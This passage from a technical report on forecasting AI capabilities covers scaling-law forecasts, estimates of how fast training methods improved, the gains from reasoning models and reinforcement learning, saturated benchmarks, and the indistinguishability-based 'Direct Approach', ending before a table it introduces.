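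The network also forecast scores on 13 tasks excluded from its training, more accurately than sigmoids fitted to those tasks. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the intended rate. However, it needs data from the first fifth of a run to forecast the rest. A company could use it to decide whether to continue training a model, but not to estimate before training begins how good a model a given budget will produce.

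The methods faced tests of very different difficulty, so their errors can't be ranked directly:

| Method | Use of loss | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on general text | 20 times | Up to 2.9% of the error rate for the average at 6.9 billion parameters, up to 82% for one task |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Loss on correct answers | About 4 orders of magnitude | Slightly too low on one benchmark |
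| Bhagia and colleagues | Loss on correct answers | About 100 times | About 2 points on four tasks, 6.9 on four others |
| Krajewski and colleagues | None | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | None | 1,000 times for Delphi | Within 3 points for Delphi |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Probabilities of individual tokens | Up to 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points |

Only Meta's forecast concerned a model near the largest of its day, and it covered a single benchmark that was almost saturated. The Delphi forecast is the harder test, because the small models scored close to zero on GSM8K and the large one was still far from the ceiling. Both developers used one family of models with a consistent recipe, apart from the Llama 2 models that Meta added to its sigmoid. An outside forecaster predicting another company's next model usually doesn't know its training text, and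 can't run the small models that would show how that text changes the curve.

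## How much training methods improved between 2012 and 2023, and since

An outside forecaster who can't see a company's next training recipe usually assumes that it will match the last one. Recipes keep improving, so this assumption makes forecasts too low. The size of the error depends on the rate of improvement, which estimates put anywhere from a factor of barely above 1 to about 20 per year.

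### Compute requirements that halve every eight months

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each result gave a model's loss on one of three standard collections of text, along with its size, its amount of training data and its publication date. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

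$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods have the same effect as compute growing at the rate g_N + g_D. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

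An eight-month halving is a gain of 2.8 times a year, and the ends of the interval correspond to 64 and 1.5 times a year. The gain enters a forecast as a multiplier on compute:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{\,t}$$

C is the planned training compute, g is the yearly gain, and t is now the number of years between the models used in the fit and the model being forecast. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, which gives a multiplier of about 19. GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with GPT-3's methods. Across the interval, the multiplier ranges from about 3 to about 130,000.

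In the opening section's worked example, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score. A forecast that assumes training methods stop improving therefore underestimates the score by 10 × log₁₀ g points for each year ahead, or 4.5 points a year when g is 2.8. It also predicts dates that are too late. At the same g, if training budgets grow fourfold a year, a score that this forecast puts ten years away takes less than six years to reach.

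The estimated yearly rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold in the same period, so a forecaster who ignored improvements in methods would have missed more than a third of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. But no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times, and Ho and colleagues warn that some improvements may work only at large scale and others only at small scale.

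### Did better methods get credit for more data?

Estimating how fast training methods improved is difficult using published models, because companies choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If a company with excellent methods already leads, it may see no need for an enormous dataset, while its rivals use more text to make up for weaker methods. Large datasets would then tend to go with weaker methods, making data look less useful than it is. In a statistical fit, the remaining improvement would be attributed to the passing of time, so the estimate of progress in methods would be too high.

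Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the bias can also make the estimate too low, if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study and assuming a true gain of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

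There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. If data is the only input, that rate equals the yearly effect of better methods on log loss, divided by the exponent for data. Experiments with fixed methods give an exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If only the exponent is wrong, their rate is about nine times too high, and compute requirements halve every six years instead of every eight months.

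Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, and the ninefold correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues mostly fitted their curves without a floor, which makes exponents too small, as it did for the Pythia models. Part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 may therefore come from the missing floor rather than from selection. That part needs no correction, because a missing floor shrinks the yearly effect in the same proportion as the exponent, and dividing one by the other still gives the right rate. Ho and colleagues also found that adding a floor hardly changed their halving time.

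### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by running experiments. They changed one part of a small transformer's design or training at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or the method of encoding word order. Most changes gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2x.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured only 7.9 times. Including other researchers' estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76 times, roughly 1/300 of 22,000.

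They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute. Suppose reducible loss is K₁C^(−γ₁) for the old method and K₂C^(−γ₂) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor G by which the old method needs more compute than the new one:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/\gamma_1} C^{\,\gamma_2/\gamma_1 - 1}$$

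If the two exponents are equal, G is the same at every scale, and a single multiplier describes the improvement. If the new method has the larger exponent, G grows with the budget, even without further inventions.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times at 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute used in 2017, when Google introduced the transformer, gives an advantage of about 77 times. At the 2023 level, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, moving from LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352 times. Switching to Chinchilla's rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose value depends on compute account for 88% of the total.

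This total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 and covers 11 years instead of nine, which works out to a 2.1-fold improvement a year. It depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. The figure of 352 is therefore rough, but the experiments directly show that the advantage grew within the range they covered.

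### The same models can show fast progress or none

If gains grow with compute, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline and on how much compute the models use.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Every model has the same design, and only the training budget grows. The compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 times when measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

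The zero in this example depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger advantages, 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in one and 7 times at 10²² in the other. In both, the advantage increased with compute, so the series probably shows some progress against dense transformers too. The two rates would still differ because the LSTM has a flatter curve.

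The measured gain depends as much on the amount of compute as on the reference. Working from an earlier version of Gundlach's study, Forethought puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400 times with compute budgets growing as they actually did, or a doubling about every 7 months. For a model whose budget stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155 times, or a doubling about every 13 months, and most of it came from the switch to transformers.

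A capability forecast should measure improvements in training methods against the method used to train the models behind its fitted curve. Finnveden fitted curves to GPT-3 and smaller versions of it, which were all transformers. His projection therefore included the transformer's steeper slope, and adding the gain over LSTMs would have counted it twice.

Gundlach's figures allow a rough estimate of what remains. Compared with transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, the gain between 2017 and 2023 is 3.7 × 2.6, or 9.6 times, which is 1.46 times a year. Adding Gundlach's highest allowances for better data (3 times) and better tokenizers (1.7 times) would raise this to about 1.9 times a year. Also replacing the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts with a sevenfold one would raise it to roughly 2.4.

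If the true gain over the models behind a fit is 1.46 times a year, a five-year forecast that assumes training methods don't improve would be 8 points too low on the hypothetical benchmark. Correcting it with the 2.8 times a year from Ho and colleagues would make the error larger, leaving the forecast 14 points too high.

### How much of the progress is better text

Calling all of this progress "algorithmic" may be misleading. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the difference comes from the training text, because developers replaced raw web pages with filtered, rewritten and synthetic material aimed at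 the tasks they cared about.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer training text and newer model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

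Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44, but the joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. But their joint figure suggests that the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute, much as the changes in Gundlach's experiments did.

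The split of the improvement between better text and a better training recipe could be quite different in a large model. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. Some changes to the recipe, such as those that keep training stable, matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, and they would save little or no compute in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

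The measured value of training text also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of its extra material was of little use for English multiple-choice questions. The ranking might well be reversed on a coding test.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually count only the small model's run, so gains that came from the larger model look like gains from a more efficient training method. This matters less when forecasting the most capable models at a given time, which usually have no stronger model to learn from.

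### Faster rates from benchmark scores

Newer estimates use test scores instead of loss and tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within a family trained by a single recipe, the slope k gives the gain in capability from a given increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The researchers subtract the contribution of compute from the overall trend and attribute the rest, Δb a year, to better methods. The yearly compute-equivalent gain is then:

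$$g = e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The slope in this calculation is an average across three families of Meta's models, each of which implies a different yearly gain. The first LLaMA family gives the fivefold gain mentioned in the opening section. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold gain (95% interval 1 to 10). LLaMA 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain (interval 7 to 50) because its capability rose less with compute, so better methods would have to account for more of the overall trend. The researchers trust this last figure less but found no strong reason to exclude it.

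The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods at fixed compute account for roughly 0.3 units of that, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If the central estimate is right, a forecast that assumes methods don't improve misses slightly more than half of each year's progress.

Some of the difference from the 2024 estimate is because benchmark scores reflect post-training, including the training of reasoning models, while Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining. Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates, and its best guess for all training combined is a gain of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. As simple evidence for a fast rate, it notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 despite using about the same training compute, which suggests a gain of a factor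 of 2 to 5 a year.

The next table uses the estimates to show how many points per year a forecast falls short if it assumes training methods don't improve, again assuming that ten times the compute adds 10 points.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Forecast too low by, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 | 4.5 points (2–18) |
| The same with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 1.12 times | Not given | 0.5 points |
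| Gundlach and colleagues, against LSTMs | 2.1 times | Not given | 3.2 points |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 1.46 times | Not given | 1.6 points |
| Patel and Han, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | 2.0 points (1.7–2.2) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA | 5 times | 2–10 | 7 points (3–10) |
| The same, LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1–10 | 6 points (0–10) |
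| The same, LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7–50 | 13 points (8–17) |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 2–50 | 10 points (3–17) |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. For extending a curve fitted to transformers' pretraining loss, the most useful estimates are those between about 1.5 and 2.5 times a year. Predicting the scores of finished models requires a higher figure. In both cases, the shortfall in points would be smaller on a benchmark close to its ceiling.

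### Will AI research change the rate?

All of these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and two studies from October 2026 give different impressions of how much these systems can contribute.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and their best attempt set the standard.

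Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Among leading models, compute efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, and have improved more slowly at going beyond it.

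*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The published technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

The two results are compatible, because improving a score step by step differs from inventing a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. But the same was true of the human experts, so a task limited to 40 hours on one processor may leave little room for invention. The test that Owen and Bye describe is also demanding, because it compares agents with a single human success and doesn't count the human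 projects that failed.

How far AI can speed up progress therefore depends on where the gains come from. If most come from better training text, agents could contribute a lot. They can filter a collection of text in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The same approach suits tuning an optimiser. When the company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small GPT model in fewer steps, the winning changes were to the optimiser.

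If most gains come from rare changes that help only at large scale, agents will have a harder time finding them. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a researcher limited to smaller runs could easily miss the advantage of Chinchilla's. Choosing experiments better helps only up to a point, because someone still has to pay for the large runs. The TasteVal tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

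Some researchers expect a feedback loop, in which better AI systems find better training methods, which produce still better systems. In the usual model, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows otherwise, and Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of 1. Correcting for faster recent progress would raise r. Accounting for scale-dependent gains lowers it, because the usual estimates attribute to research some improvements that came from larger budgets. Epoch AI considers a runaway loop less likely than it did before reviewing this evidence, but doesn't rule it out.

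A constant yearly multiplier would miss any such acceleration. If AI research doubled the pace of improvement on a logarithmic scale, a gain of 3 times a year would become 9 times. The frozen forecast would then fall behind by about 10 points a year instead of about 5, and a forecast that kept the old multiplier would fall behind by about 5.

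## Reasoning models and gains that pretraining loss does not record

Forecasters can account for better pretraining methods by applying a yearly multiplier to compute, but not every improvement comes from pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, whose advantage came from training after pretraining and from the time it spent on each question. Neither lowers pretraining loss, so even a perfect forecast of o1's pretraining loss would have missed most of the improvement in its scores.

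### Rewards for right answers

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. Training then makes successful attempts more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward, r, with the average of the group:

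$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The program then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

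OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States.

### The same loss, several scores

A forecast based on pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning or for longer thinking before an answer. Developers measure pretraining loss on ordinary text, and reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than good predictions of that text, so there is no reason to expect the loss to fall. Thinking for longer doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't change the loss.

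On AIME, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. All three scores come from the same parameters, so the pretraining loss is the same.

Extra attempts alone would not have been enough, since taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, only from 9% to 13%.

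Measuring loss on a benchmark's correct answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, doesn't capture the gains from reasoning either. The probability that a reasoning model assigns to the correct answer depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand, which the benchmark doesn't supply.

### GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining run

OpenAI took the other route with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model yet and says it answers without thinking first.

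GPT-4.5 seems to have improved as much as expected from larger pretraining. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that the model matched what the company expected from the next order of magnitude. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. That extrapolation assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, but OpenAI declined to disclose the figure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025).

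The next table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model, at its "high" setting. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU. The last two tests cover coding.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| MMMLU | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
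| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, as a forecast based on pretraining loss would predict. But its AIME score was 38 points below o1's single-attempt score from five months earlier. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the same kind of forecast would have put o1's AIME score at about 9%, 65 points below the actual 74%.

Reasoning training doesn't improve scores on every benchmark. On MMMLU, o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o, and on SWE-Lancer Diamond it did much worse. The size of the forecast's error therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

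### One scale for 179 models

Comparing models on a few tests chosen by one company has obvious limits. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from its 38 benchmarks, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

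A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Capability and difficulty affect the predicted scores only through their difference, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at WinoGrande's difficulty. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

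The last column of the next table shows the score each capability would correspond to on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 5.

| Model | Capability | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | About 2 × 10²⁶, if ten times GPT-4's | 37% |
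| o1 (high) | 2.28 | Base model's, plus 1–30% | 60% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 90% |

All the compute figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI gives the range for GPT-4o and assumes that reasoning training for o1 and related models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. o1's base model is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* states that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o, while Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor".

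Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI was short of time and so put its effort into post-training a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5.

The capability gaps can be roughly converted into compute. With the average slope of 0.168 from Meta's model families, closing the gap of 0.51 between GPT-4o and o1 would take about 21 times as much training compute (e^(0.51/0.168)). The slopes of the individual families give multiples from 13 to 70. Epoch AI's own rough estimate is that reasoning training is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold.

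On the hypothetical benchmark where ten times the compute adds 10 points, a 21-fold gain corresponds to 13 points. The reasoning training added at most 30% to the compute, which corresponds to about 1 point. A forecaster who knew o1's total training compute exactly would still have predicted a score about 12 points too low. A forecast from total compute would probably have ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order.

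The researchers acknowledge that the scale's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so it may exaggerate the advantage of reasoning models. A single score also doesn't show how models differ on particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted.

### Does strong pretraining do the real work?

Someone who forecasts from loss could reply that reinforcement learning only works on a model that is already good. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4.5, saying that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. The reward calculation supports this. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance and so almost never gets a success to learn from.

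The best evidence for this reply comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, this formula described the share of puzzles solved:

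$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref}\right)$$

L is the pretraining loss, N the model's size, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount. At a given C_RL, models with lower loss almost always scored higher. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

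Loss is therefore still useful, but a forecast based on loss alone leaves out C_RL, which the formula also requires. A curve fitted to models without reinforcement learning will underpredict the scores of models that have had it, however good their pretraining was. Stronger pretraining can make the error larger, because the same increase in reinforcement learning adds more to the score.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only made them more reliable, a forecaster could treat the share of problems the base model solves in many attempts as a ceiling on the trained model's score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training, allowing 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt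 but fewer in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, however, training raised a model's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The base model's score with many attempts is therefore not a dependable ceiling.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The obvious remedy is to measure how scores depend on reinforcement learning and add that to the forecast. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for such a law, and found that an S-shaped curve worked better than a power law:

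$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score up to 100,000. For a larger model, the curve was fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000. The test problems were held out from the same collection as the training problems, so these results show much less about performance on a new benchmark.

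The ceiling depends on details of the training method. In one comparison, computing the output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, though the same change made little difference in the final recipe. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. A curve fitted to one company's training recipe may therefore give the wrong ceiling for another's.

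*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated across model sizes instead. It found that the share of wrong answers fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent that grew with model size but levelled off for the largest models. A law fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters predicted the progress of a 72-billion-parameter model. The gains from training on mathematics hardly carried over to coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

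Cheng and colleagues tested whether such curves also predict scores on other kinds of task. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fitted the early steps almost equally well. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

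An extrapolation this short can't settle which shape is right, as with the curves for pretrained models. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and follows the S-shaped curve with B equal to 1 would score 40%, 50% and 60% at half, one and two times C_mid. Those scores also lie exactly on a straight line in the logarithm of compute. At twice the largest of these budgets, the line gives 70% and the curve 68%, but at ten times the largest, they give 93% and 77%. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, so an outside forecaster would have needed to extrapolate well beyond the range of these tests.

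Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated much further, but in video games rather than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they predicted performance in two games with up to 100 times as much compute. The predictions worked when they rated players against each other on the same levels, as in chess, but not when they used the average game score. In one of the games, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and they argue that scaling laws need not exist for every task.

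### Thousands of agents for days

Reinforcement learning was at first a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning training at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest complete training runs were above 10²⁶. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, compute that started at 1% of the pretraining amount would equal it in eight months, which is why Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year.

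The use of computation at answer time has grown even more noticeably. In 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The model scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. A forecast that predicts loss from training compute, and then a score from loss, would give the same result whether one copy of the model answers in a minute or thousands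 of copies work for days.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

The benchmarks used in most loss-based forecasts now barely distinguish leading models. GPT-4 reached the ceiling on ARC and HellaSwag. By September 2024, OpenAI considered GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH too easy to distinguish the best models. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 90.8%, but the weaker preview version of o1 scored 92.3%.

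WinoGrande had more room for improvement, but its scores rise slowly with capability. The capability scale's formula gives scores of 89% for GPT-4.5, 91% for o1 and 93% for GPT-5. A WinoGrande forecast could therefore miss nearly all of the difference between these models and still be only a few points off.

Harder tests separate models better for a while, but their scores often depend on factors that a loss-based forecast leaves out. In early 2025, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME, 51 points above GPT-4.5, mostly because it had reasoning training and used more compute before answering. That score already left little room for later models to improve.

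## Forecasts that drop some of the assumptions

Forecasters who doubt that they can predict benchmark scores from loss can leave one of the two out of the forecast. Epoch AI's Direct Approach keeps loss and replaces benchmarks with a judge who tries to tell a model's writing from a person's. Two newer methods keep benchmarks and leave out loss, one starting from a model's release date and the other from its pretraining compute.

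### A judge instead of a benchmark

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that a model is competent at a task if nobody can distinguish its work from a competent person's. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games are much shorter than that. For a model that could automate science, the corresponding measure is how much of its scientific writing an expert would have to read to tell it from a human scientist's.

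Loss helps to answer this because it determines how much evidence each token gives about who wrote a text. An ideal judge would know how likely a human author was to write each token and how likely the model was. The ratio of the human's probability to the model's is the evidence from that token. On human writing, the logarithm of this ratio averages the model's loss minus the true unpredictability of human text. If the scaling law's floor equals that unpredictability, this average is the reducible loss, R.

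A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge will be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the net evidence collected averages 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the expected length of text, k:

$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{R}$$

People need more text than an ideal judge does, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor, s, which is how many times as much text a human expert needs. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 by the corrected formula, so an ideal judge would need 11 tokens to identify its writing. With a slowdown factor of 53, a person would need about 580 tokens, or some 400 words.

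The scaling law then converts the required R into compute. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The next table gives the compute needed to write that much text without detection, using Epoch AI's median guess for the slowdown factor and its 15th and 85th percentiles.

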